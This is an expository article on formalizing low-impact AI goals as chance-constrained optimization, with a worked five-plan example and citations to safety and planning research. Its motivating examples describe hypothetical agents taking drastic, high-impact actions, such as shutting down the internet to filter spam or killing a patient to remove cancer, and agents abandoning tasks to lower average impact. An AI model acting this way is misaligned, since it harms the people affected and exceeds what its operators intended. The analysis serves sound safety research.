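# Recasting "do the task well enough, then minimize impact" as chance-constrained optimization

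## What is a goal of doing a task well enough and then minimizing impact?

In AI safety research, a low-impact goal is an instruction to an artificial agent to carry out a task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. In one version, the agent considers only plans that give the task an adequate probability of success, and chooses the one with the smallest effects. A designer can write this as a ranking of plans that puts the task first, ignores improvements in the chance of success beyond a cap, and uses impact to decide between plans that are equal on the task. The designer can also write it as an optimization problem, which is to minimize expected impact subject to a success probability of at least p. It is unclear whether the two formulations always agree, or whether a standard agent, which maximizes the average of a single number, can have such a goal at all.

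### Why an agent that maximizes success takes drastic steps

These proposals respond to the worry that a very powerful system could do great harm while pursuing a goal that looks harmless. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the examples "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system would pursue these goals as its owners expect, by improving a production line, sorting messages or searching for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system has more options, and the wording of the goals rules out few of them. It could filter all spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

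More careful wording might fix those examples, which result from careless wording, but a second difficulty would remain. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk by the then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates it with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that scores a full cauldron 1 and anything else 0, and that searches for the action with the highest expected score. The goal looks limited because extra buckets earn no extra points, but an action's expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and that probability can nearly always be raised a little. If the program assigns a 99.9% probability to success and the broom has resources to spare, it will use them to reduce the remaining 0.1% chance of failure,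 since the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Such a score gives the agent no reason to limit its spending. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

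### How low-impact proposals respond

A low-impact proposal replaces the list with a general measure of change. Amodei and colleagues think a designer who wrote "perform task X" often meant something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". To achieve this, they mention penalizing changes to the environment or giving the system a limited budget of change. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of how to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate "and do nothing else". Producing the strawberries is hard enough to need a powerful system, and low-impact research is about getting that system to do nothing else.

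Armstrong and Levinstein give the penalty its general form:

U = u − μR

Here u measures performance on the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. R has no bound, but u is meant to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no gain on the task can offset an enormous impact.

To compute R, the agent needs a baseline to compare the world with, and Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. One of their candidate measures uses millions or billions of miscellaneous facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that no agent could take over the world without affecting some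 of them. Naiff and Goel divide the general problem into three parts, which are choosing the baseline world, choosing the measure of difference, and giving the agent a model good enough to predict its effects. Each part can go wrong. For example, if the baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

Even with a good R, someone has to set μ. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to use the obvious method of starting with a μ so large that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The operators might lower μ a million times without effect, then skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. There may be no useful range, because reports and discussion of the mere fact that an AI acted could change the course of AI development or economic policy.

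A threshold on the task is an attractive alternative to μ because people have a better idea of what "good enough" means than of the exchange rate between paperclips and atmospheric pressure. The 2015 forum post *Defining a limited satisficer* describes the agent that many people have in mind, which makes the least effort needed to reach its goal and disturbs the outside world no more than it must. A reader's comment on the post formalizes this as "min n(x) s.t. u(x)>u_0", where n(x) measures the effort and harmful side effects of a solution x, u(x) measures its quality, and u_0 is the level that suffices. Replacing u(x) with the probability of success and n(x) with expected impact gives essentially the optimization problem stated at the outset. However, the agent in the post would be content not to reach its goal if doing so required making a mess of the world, which a goal that puts the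 task first does not allow.

### Policies, lotteries and five plans

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. A plan is a simple case. Because the world is uncertain, following a policy leads to a *lottery*, decision theory's term for a probability distribution over outcomes. Two numbers summarize the lottery here. The *success probability*, s, is the probability that the task gets done if the agent follows the policy. The *expected impact*, I, is the average size of the policy's effects on the world, by the designer's chosen measure. The *threshold*, p, is the success probability that counts as good enough.

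Taking an average assumes that each outcome has its own impact. Not all proposed measures work that way. Armstrong and Levinstein's billion-fact measure compares two whole probability distributions, and it cannot be calculated by giving each outcome a number and averaging. Measures that do score each outcome are simpler, and they are the natural place to start because any difficulty with them cannot be due to an exotic choice of R. An average also hides spread: an expected impact of 100 may be a certain impact of 100 or a 1% chance of 10,000.

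The following five plans serve as the example throughout, with p = 0.95 unless another value is stated.

| Plan | Success probability s | Expected impact I |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.90 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 4.5 |
| Thorough | 0.98 | 5 |
| Drastic | 0.999 | 100 |

For the cauldron, Light might be a few trips with a bucket, and Drastic an army of brooms with a dammed river in reserve. The units of impact are arbitrary, so the important comparison is how much impact each added point of success requires from row to row. Light achieves 90 percentage points of success with one unit of impact. Going from Light to Medium adds 3.5 units for 6 points, and going from Medium to Thorough adds only half a unit for another 2. Going from Thorough to Drastic adds 95 units for 1.9 points. Any conclusion from such a table depends on the impact measure tracking the changes that people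 care about and on s being an honest estimate.

### Two places for the cap

A *lexicographic* ranking compares plans the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. If the agent ranks plans by success probability first and low impact second, it picks Drastic, since 0.999 is the highest success probability in the table and no other plan ties with it. Impact therefore doesn't affect the choice. The ranking needs a cap on success, which can go in either of two places.

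One is the outcome. The designer declares that a finished task is worth 1, an unfinished task 0, and nothing is worth more than 1. If the task comes in degrees, the designer counts ten paperclips as full marks and ignores the eleventh. This is the cap on Mickey's broom, and the bound that Armstrong and Levinstein put on u is a cap of the same sort. For a task that is either done or not done, the expected score of a plan is

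1 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = s,

so an agent with this cap still maximizes s and still picks Drastic. Using impact to break ties does not help, because two plans that would both fill the cauldron if all went well are still not tied when one of them is slightly more likely to go wrong. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula the penalty μR has to do all the restraining.

The cap can instead go on the probability. The agent then compares plans by the smaller of s and p, written min(s, p), and turns to impact when these are equal. In symbols, it ranks policy A above policy B if

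min(s(A), p) > min(s(B), p), or
min(s(A), p) = min(s(B), p) and I(A) < I(B).

This is the *capped lexicographic goal*. With p = 0.95, the capped scores are 0 for Nothing, 0.90 for Light, and 0.95 for Medium, Thorough and Drastic. The agent takes Medium because it has the least impact of the three tied options. The task has strict priority below the cap, so the agent ranks Medium above Light no matter how much smaller Light's impact might be. Any probability of success above the cap counts for nothing, so the agent passes over Thorough even though it would halve the risk of failure, from 4% to 2%, for half a unit more impact.

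The two caps are easy to confuse in ordinary speech because both sound like instructions to stop trying at some point. An agent told "Just fill the cauldron, that's enough" never reaches that point if it is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it is told "Be 95% sure of filling the cauldron, that's enough", it can meet that condition before it acts.

### The chance-constrained program

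The optimization problem looks like this:

minimize I(π) over all available policies π, subject to s(π) ≥ p.

The condition s(π) ≥ p is a *chance constraint*, which requires an event to have at least a stated probability. Three plans in the table meet it at p = 0.95. Medium has the least expected impact of the three, so the program chooses it, as the capped ranking does.

Chance constraints come from industrial planning. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the method to work for Standard Oil of New Jersey on making, storing and distributing heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. The planners first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but solving for the worst case meant treating the weather as if it had "clairvoyant malevolence". Although the company had declared that it would meet all demand,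 winter demand could exceed what its resources could satisfy, and had done so several times. The planners therefore wanted a rule that would almost always hold. Requiring certainty would be just as unworkable in the table of plans, where even Drastic has p < 1.

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the approach as a general tool for planning over time under uncertainty. In the general form that Charnes and colleagues give, the planner looks for a decision rule (here, a policy) that minimizes the expected value of one function while other conditions each hold with at least a prescribed probability. The program above is the case where the function is impact and the only condition is that the task gets done. The planner chooses which rules to permit, whether only decisions fixed in advance or also rules that respond to observations or use a random draw. The program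 limits the total probability of failure but does not specify the circumstances in which the rule may fail.

The link with "good enough" dates from 1963. The economist Herbert Simon had coined the word *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice", for decision-making that seeks an acceptable result instead of the best one. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, distinguished three kinds of objective a planner may pursue under chance constraints. The E model optimizes an expected value, the V model minimizes a variance, and the P model maximizes the probability of some event. They connected Simon's idea with the P model. Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, credit Charnes and Cooper with being the first to formulate satisficing mathematically, as the maximization of a success probability.

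In the terms used here, that puts the cap on the outcome. Charnes and Kirby (1965) explain in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the P model suits a person or firm that wants to reach a certain level of satisfaction "with as large a probability as possible" and gains nothing by exceeding that level. They therefore expect many decision rules to tie for best, and a second criterion such as impact could then choose among them. But the tied rules all share the highest attainable probability, so a P-model agent given the five plans chooses Drastic. Minimizing expected impact under a chance constraint is an E model, in which the constraint sets what probability is "good enough". Someone who reads that Charnes and Cooper formalized satisficing in 1963 could easily mistake the P model for the low-impact goal.

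The objective and constraint can also be swapped. Jaillet and colleagues present both versions, one that minimizes cost while keeping a measure of reliability above a set level, and one that maximizes reliability within a cost budget. They remark that decision-makers often find a cost target easier to interpret than the reliability parameter in their model. For a low-impact agent, the second version is the impact budget that Amodei and colleagues mention. The agent would choose Thorough whether the budget was 5 or 99. That may be a sensible design, but it limits impact first and then does the task as well as that limit allows, which reverses the priority in "do the task well enough, then minimize impact".

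### Four aims

The phrase packs together several wishes that a formal goal can satisfy or fail separately. Every version of the goal, whether a ranking, a constrained program or a single utility function (a number for each outcome, to be averaged), will have to answer to these four:

1. Stop striving once success is likely enough.
2. Do not trade success below p for lower impact.
3. Take the least impact among adequate plans.
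4. Do not pay a huge impact for a tiny gain in success.

The first and third aims overlap with a distinction Soares draws between research on mild optimization, or "don't try too hard", and research on impact measures, which is about avoiding large unanticipated consequences. The second aim keeps the agent useful, because an agent told only to minimize impact would do best by doing nothing. At p = 0.95, choosing Medium meets all four aims. Choosing Drastic meets only the second, and choosing Light fails the second.

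The aims can conflict. If p is raised to 0.985, Thorough, at 0.98, falls short, leaving Drastic as the only adequate plan. The second aim then requires the agent to choose Drastic, which adds 95 units of impact over Thorough to gain 1.9 percentage points of success. The fourth aim rules out this kind of trade. The capped ranking and the chance-constrained program both satisfy the second aim and choose Drastic. A penalty on impact, or equivalently a finite weight on success, can satisfy the fourth instead.

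## When do the capped lexicographic goal and the chance constraint choose the same plan?

The capped ranking and the chance-constrained program have the same best plans whenever at least one available plan succeeds with probability p or more. If no plan does, the program has no solution, but the ranking still has a best plan.

### Why they agree when the threshold is within reach

The two formulations have the same optimal policies if at least one available policy has a success probability s ≥ p. The highest possible capped score, min(s, p), is then p, and a policy reaches it exactly when it satisfies the chance constraint. Both formulations therefore minimize expected impact over the same set of policies. If several policies share the lowest expected impact, both formulations allow any of them.

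The proof requires no assumptions about the impact measure. It also covers infinite sets of policies, but there impacts may keep falling without reaching a minimum, and then neither formulation has a best policy. In the table, with p = 0.95, Medium is the best plan under both formulations, provided the agent can't randomize between plans. The formulations agree only on the best plan. The lexicographic ranking also puts Light above Nothing, whereas the chance-constrained program rules out both without comparing them.

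Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, treat the same question for any number of objectives. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each one except the last, and the agent ignores anything above a threshold when it compares policies. If the agent can meet all the thresholds at once, the order of the objectives with thresholds no longer matters, and the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty, and a constrained MDP adds limits on other expected totals, such as fuel used. A success probability fits this format because it equals the expected total reward when the agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

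Even when the two formulations choose the same plan in theory, a trained agent may not find it. Q-learning, a popular training method, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible from the next state onwards. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the equation behind Q-learning does not hold for thresholded goals. Low-impact tasks belong to a common class of problems in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern how the agent gets there, and Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate failures on problems of this class.

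Capping the outcome still leads the agent to choose Drastic, because it applies the cap before averaging. If u is 1 when the task gets done and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over outcomes, a plan scores E[min(u, 1)] = s, its probability of success. Capping after averaging would give min(E[u], p) instead.

In automated planning, *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan and colleagues, 2017) proposes the "min-cost given max-prob" criterion, which selects the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest success probability. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) argues that such policies may be too conservative and instead allows any policy whose failure probability is at most a chosen ε, which is a chance constraint with p = 1 − ε.

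In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel compared a planner that maximizes the probability of success before it considers cost with one that minimizes cost while keeping that probability at or above a threshold. They simulated a car crossing a grid where its tires may go flat and the spares lie along a longer border route, and an agent crossing a river above a waterfall. Over 20 evenly spaced thresholds, the second planner reduced the average cost of successful trips by 10% to 23% on the grids and by 23% to 50% at the river, depending on the instance. Some of these thresholds were very low, so part of the reduction comes from tolerating frequent failure.

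### When no plan reaches the threshold

If the designer sets p at 0.9995, none of the five plans satisfies the constraint, and the program has no solution. The ranking does not need one. Since every success probability is now below the cap, every capped score is simply s, and the agent takes Drastic. If s* is the highest success probability that any available policy attains, the ranking always gives the same answer as this program:

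minimize I(π) subject to s(π) ≥ min(p, s*).

A designer who starts from the chance-constrained program must therefore decide what the agent does when no plan reaches p. Maximizing s is the choice that reproduces the capped lexicographic goal's ranking.

That choice recreates the problem of the broom that will not stop. The cap restrains the agent only if the agent can reach it, so a threshold even slightly too high to reach removes the restraint altogether. An agent that underestimates its chances would behave the same way even if p were attainable. The harm depends on the available options. If these were only Nothing and Light, an agent that maximized s would take Light, with an impact of 1 and a 90% chance of success, and few people would object.

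The opposite fallback is to do nothing. This limits impact, but a small shortfall in the chance of success can make the agent refuse to act. With p = 0.95 and only Nothing and Light to choose from, the agent would refuse a 90% chance of success at one unit of impact, but would act if the chance were 95%. This breaks the second aim, since the agent gives up 90 percentage points of success below p to avoid one unit of impact. Stopping after work has begun can also cause harm, for example by leaving a half-finished roof open to the rain.

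The agent could also ask the user which features of its surroundings it may alter. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that leaves alone every feature the user might not want changed. If it finds none, it asks the user and plans again. A later version stops when it detects that side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this unsuitable where users expect the agent to finish the task and reduce the side effects as far as possible.

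That method puts the firm limit on side effects and compromises on the task, whereas the capped goal puts the task first. The procedure would still work for a threshold on success. An agent given the threshold p = 0.9995 could report that it can achieve 0.98 with an impact of 5, or 0.999 with an impact of 100, and let its operators decide. Most operators would presumably lower the threshold. Asking requires someone available to answer and an agent that reports its estimates honestly.

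### What the threshold does and does not restrain

Even when p is attainable, the agent will accept any amount of impact to reach it. Both formulations therefore rule out a huge impact for a tiny gain only when the gain lies above the threshold. In the table, raising p from 0.98 to 0.981 moves the agent from Thorough to Drastic. A designer who doesn't know where impact starts to climb steeply can't tell whether a given p falls before or after that point.

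Tercan and Prabhu's format accepts several thresholds, which allows a partial repair. The designer could rank "keep expected impact at or below 50" first, the capped success probability second, and low impact third. With p = 0.985, Drastic then fails the first test, and Thorough has the best chance of success among the remaining plans. However, the impact ceiling now takes strict priority over the task, and someone has to choose the number 50.

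Above the threshold, the agent has no reason to do better than p. Suppose that in one case in a hundred, Medium succeeds only through an extra step with an impact of 50, such as draining a neighbor's well. A policy that follows Medium but gives up in that case has s = 0.95 and

I = 4.5 − 0.01 × 50 = 4.

The agent prefers it to Medium. Giving up seems right in this example, because the agent uses its permitted failures to avoid the most disruptive step. But it would give up just as readily to reduce impact by a thousandth of a unit. Roche and colleagues observed this tendency in one of their grid problems, where their planner's success probability stayed close to each threshold they tried.

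Averaging over all runs can even make failure attractive, because a run that fails early costs little. Roche and colleagues give the example of a safe route that always reaches the goal at a cost of 20, and a risky one that reaches it 40% of the time. The risky route costs 25 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails. Even if the planner adds a penalty of 10 for each failure, the risky route has the lower average cost:

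0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

A threshold above 0.4 rules this route out, but the same incentive remains among the policies that satisfy the constraint. To fix this, they propose averaging the cost over successful runs only because, they argue, if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds contributed nothing to putting out the fire.

The argument is reasonable for flying time but would be a mistake for impact, because a measure that ignored failed runs would leave out the impact of a drone crashing into a house. A designer who wants low impact has to average over all runs and accept that failing with little impact is one way to lower the average. Penalizing failure more heavily does not solve the problem either, because the penalty can then determine the success rate in place of the threshold. In one of the grid problems, Roche and colleagues found that a conventional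 planner with a failure penalty of 100 always reached the goal, whatever the threshold. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when the threshold was only 0.15.

A policy that only just reaches p also has no margin for error, so if the agent slightly overestimates s, the true probability is below the threshold. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) look for the strategy that meets a probability threshold and can withstand the most disturbances before falling below it. One of their examples is a drone that keeps its distance from trees in case the wind moves it off course. For a low-impact agent, resilience would compete with low impact as the criterion for choosing among adequate plans. Setting p higher than the designer needs is simpler. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 moves the agent from Medium to Thorough and adds half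 a unit of impact, but a similar increase near 0.98 would move it to Drastic.

### Thresholds relative to the best attainable result

A designer can avoid unattainable thresholds by asking the agent to come close to the best it could do. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced a model of this kind. Each objective has a *slack*, the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best attainable value in order to improve a less important objective. Tercan and Prabhu compare an absolute threshold to "I need to get there in 30 minutes" and a slack to "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could".

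For a low-impact agent with slack δ, the constraint becomes

s(π) ≥ s* − δ.

The policy that attains s* satisfies the constraint, so the constraint can always be met. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, count this as an advantage over fixed limits. They prove that a best policy exists for a class of problems in which the agent must reach a goal under uncertainty, provided that some policy is certain to reach the goal and that never reaching it has infinite cost on the main objective.

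A ranking with slack can also be turned into a series of constrained MDPs, using a procedure that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein published in 2015 and Miura and colleagues describe. The planner first optimizes the most important objective alone. It then optimizes the next objective while keeping the first within the slack of its optimum. With success and impact as the only two objectives, the planner finds s* and then minimizes I subject to s ≥ s* − δ. A ranking with slack on success is thus a chance-constrained program whose threshold the planner calculates from the situation.

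The planner has to apply the slack to the policy as a whole. Miura and colleagues explain that the earlier method of Wray and colleagues instead gives each state its own allowance and permits only actions that stay within it. In the version that Saisubramanian and colleagues use, the allowance is (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 5, each action may lose at most 0.25. The agent could not take a detour that loses 1, even if it took only one and stayed far below the total. The method can therefore produce results arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

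In the table, the best attainable success probability, s*, is 0.999. A slack of 0.05 requires a success probability of 0.949 and leads to Medium, and a slack of 0.025 requires 0.974 and leads to Thorough. A slack of 0.01 requires 0.989, which only Drastic achieves, so a relative threshold can also require any amount of impact. But it can lower the impact when no plan reaches p. With p = 0.9995, the ranking leads to Drastic, while an agent told to come within 0.025 of s* whenever p is out of reach would choose Thorough.

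The drawback is that "good enough" now depends on plans the agent will never carry out. Without Drastic in the table, s* falls to 0.98. With a slack of 0.025, the agent then needs only 0.955 and takes Medium. With Drastic included, the requirement rises to 0.974, so the agent takes Thorough, which has a higher impact. With a fixed p = 0.95, it takes Medium in both cases. This dependence would be especially concerning for powerful systems, because they have more drastic plans available.

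The designer can also set the threshold as a fraction α of s*. This criterion, called α-MCMP, modifies the min-cost-given-max-prob rule to minimize cost at a success probability of αs*. With α = 0.95, each of the five plans needs a success probability of about 0.949 to qualify, and Medium has the least impact of the single plans that do. If the planner may also give up at random, the criterion can make it abandon a task that it could certainly complete. Suppose one plan always succeeds at a cost of 101 and another succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 100. With α = 0.95, the lowest-cost policy is to start the certain plan with probability 0.95 and otherwise give up at once, for an average cost of 95.95.

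### Experiments that put the task before side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, applied slack to side effects that a designer had overlooked. The agent puts its assigned task first and minimizes side effects as far as the slack on that task allows. They report that the approach reduced side effects in three simulated domains. The 2022 account describes two domains in detail, both on 15-by-15 grids with five test problems each.

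In the first, an agent has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over certain surfaces, such as a rug, does damage that the agent's original model leaves out. The penalty is 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe. In the second, a car has to minimize a total that grows by 1 for each move at high speed and by 2 for each move at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, and the penalty is 5, or 10 if there are pedestrians nearby.

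The agent learns about the penalties from human feedback or exploration, fits a statistical model to predict them in new situations, and replans. To set the slack, the researchers solve the task once with all actions and once without the harmful ones. The difference in expected cost is the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid side effects entirely. If the task can't be done without harmful actions, the user has to choose the slack.

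Avoiding side effects in these problems usually required a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore used 15% for box-pushing problems in which some damage was unavoidable. As they raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, penalties tended to fall, while the cost of the task hardly changed. Two forms of feedback significantly reduced side effects after 500 samples. In one, the agent asks for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, and in the other, a person rejects every randomly chosen action that does any harm.

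They also tested an agent that subtracts a weighted penalty for side effects from its task reward, much as Armstrong and Levinstein's formula does. It performed poorly with learned penalties. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew in advance which actions to avoid. This is some evidence that putting the task first works better when knowledge of impact is imperfect. However, the comparison used only one weight, 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training among values from 0.1 to 0.9.

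The tests provide less evidence about the risk of failure. The researchers considered only side effects that don't prevent the agent from completing its task, so the slack applied to time or travel cost. An agent allowed to take 15% longer to deliver a box still delivers it, but one with slack on its success probability may fail to deliver it at all.

The experiments do resemble the chance constraint in one way, since the agent uses its whole allowance however little it gains. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a task in which a slack of 50% of the best value would eliminate side effects and a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of 3. An agent with the larger slack will use all of it to remove the remaining three units of penalty, which they say many users would not want. The agent with p = 0.95 makes a similar choice when it chooses Medium over Thorough.

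Later work extends the approach to groups of agents. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that cause no trouble individually but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. The system calculates a penalty for the robots' joint behavior and divides it among them according to how much each could have done to reduce it. Each robot then plans again, with its task first and its share of the penalty second. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), agents learn together to reduce side effects within a given slack on their tasks. This worked better than learning without collaboration in two domains.

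In their survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) warn that the slack method does not suit safety-critical side effects, because it gives priority to the task. Splashed pedestrians and dirty rugs are tolerable if the alternative is a much longer journey. But low-impact research was motivated by intolerable cases, such as an agent that shuts down the internet to stop spam. If an agent's only adequate plan were of that kind, the agent would carry it out.

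## Can one utility function express the constrained goal?

There is no utility function for which maximizing expected utility always gives the same choices as the constrained goal. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking of lotteries can be represented by expected utility if and only if it meets four conditions, and the constrained goal violates two of them. The older version of the goal, which caps the outcome, violates only one.

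### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that an agent maximizes the average of some number if its preferences between lotteries obey a few rules. The rules concern *mixtures*, in which a coin, possibly a biased one, decides which of two lotteries the agent gets. The usual list has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
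2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: mixing X and Y in the same proportion with any third lottery Z does not change which is preferred.
4. Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A ranking satisfies all four if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number u so that the agent ranks lotteries by *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of u. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

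*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the third axiom with two coins that have the same chance of heads. One yields an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both yield chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. The fourth axiom requires that there be some chance of heads at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

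It is easy to see why an expected-utility maximizer must obey both. Write U(X) for the expected utility of X. If a coin gives X with probability α and Z otherwise, the mixture's expected utility is

αU(X) + (1 − α)U(Z).

Replacing X with Y changes the expected utility αU(X) + (1 − α)U(Z) by α(U(Y) − U(X)), which does not depend on Z, so independence holds. As α rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility moves in a straight line from U(Z) to U(X), so it must pass through U(Y) if U(Y) lies between them, which gives continuity. A single violation of either axiom therefore proves that no utility function exists.

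The constrained goal depends on only two features of a lottery, its success probability s and its expected impact I. Both are averages over outcomes, so when two lotteries are mixed, the mixture's pair (s, I) is the weighted average of their pairs. Adding a lottery that isn't in the table of plans helps test the axioms. In *free success*, written (1, 0), the task is certain to get done and nothing else changes, as if a neighbor were going to fill the cauldron anyway. The agent may be unable to bring this about, but the axioms cover every lottery it could face.

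### A free success reverses the agent's preference

Suppose the agent with p = 0.95 must choose between Light (0.90, 1) and Thorough (0.98, 5). Light falls short of the threshold, so the agent takes Thorough.

Now suppose that someone will toss a fair coin first. On heads the neighbor fills the cauldron, and on tails the agent carries out whichever plan it chose in advance. The two options become

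Light: ((0.90 + 1)/2, (1 + 0)/2) = (0.95, 0.5)
Thorough: ((0.98 + 1)/2, (5 + 0)/2) = (0.99, 2.5).

Both options now reach the threshold, and Light has less impact, so the agent chooses Light. It preferred the other option before the same free success was mixed into both. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and it occurs under both the capped ranking and the chance-constrained program.

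The switch happens because the agent's 5% limit on failure applies to both outcomes of the coin flip combined. The agent never fails on heads, so it can fail one time in ten on tails and still meet the limit. Whether a 10% risk is acceptable on tails therefore depends on what would have happened on heads. An expected-utility maximizer's choice on tails can't depend on this, because heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of either plan.

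Mixing in failure has the opposite effect and is more worrying. When the agent can choose any of the five plans, it takes Medium. Suppose instead there is an even chance, which the agent can't change, that it never gets to start, so each plan is mixed equally with Nothing. Medium becomes (0.48, 2.25), Thorough (0.49, 2.5) and Drastic (0.4995, 50). All are now below the cap, where the capped ranking compares plans by success first, so the agent no longer holds back and plans to take Drastic if it gets to start. The chance-constrained program has to use its fallback here.

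These reversals do not depend on the numbers in the table. An agent that gives no value to success above 0.95 is indifferent between any two lotteries with equal impact and success probabilities of 0.96 and 0.98. If each is mixed evenly with Nothing, the success probabilities become 0.48 and 0.49, the impacts are still equal, and the agent prefers the second. So a ranking based on s and I must violate independence if it ignores extra success above the threshold and values it below. The first two of the four aims are to stop striving once success is likely enough and never to trade away success below p. Together they conflict with independence if "stop striving" means that further success is worth nothing.

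The conflict disappears only when p is 0 or 1. With p = 0, the agent minimizes expected impact, which is the same as maximizing expected utility with u equal to minus the impact. With p = 1, nothing can exceed the cap, so the capped ranking becomes the plain lexicographic one.

### Preferences that jump at the threshold

The constrained goal also violates continuity. Free success is better than Thorough, and Thorough is better than Nothing, so continuity requires some mixture of free success and Nothing to be exactly as good as Thorough. A mixture with probability α of free success has the pair (α, 0). If α is at least 0.95, the mixture meets the threshold with no impact and is better than Thorough. If α is lower, the mixture misses the threshold and is worse, so there is no α at which the agent is indifferent between the mixture and Thorough.

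The jump occurs because the task has strict priority. If the agent would accept a slightly lower chance of success for a large enough cut in impact, it would be indifferent at some point.

### The same problem in insurance and investment

Insurance and investment theorists encountered this difficulty decades before work on low-impact agents began. In their version, expected profit takes the place of low impact, and avoiding ruin takes the place of completing the task. Borch's *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance* describes the classical theory of how an insurer should buy cover for its own risks. The insurer picks the arrangement with the highest expected profit among those that keep the probability of ruin below a limit α. An earlier actuary, Alf Guldberg, had left the value of α to subjective judgment or outside conditions.

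Borch found this unsatisfactory because it depends on only two properties of the distribution of profits, its mean and the part below zero, and an insurer would surely care about others. He recommended maximizing a utility function instead. In a 1968 book, he observed that no utility function can represent the preferences behind a chance constraint with a fixed α. Borch's paradox is a separate argument about investors who consider only the mean and variance of their returns. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) examines that argument.

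Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, reports Borch's observation and traces it to the axioms of expected utility. If α is fixed, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for even a small increase in the probability of ruin, which violates both the continuity and independence axioms. Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should not fix α in advance, but should find the best portfolio for every possible α and then choose among them by weighing the probability of ruin against expected wealth. Some proponents of the method had conceded that the final choice of α might depend on this trade-off.

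A designer following Arzac's advice for a low-impact agent would look at the whole table of plans before choosing p, see how steeply impact rises beyond Thorough, and presumably set p no higher than 0.98. But then the trade-off between success and impact determines the threshold, and the task no longer has strict priority.

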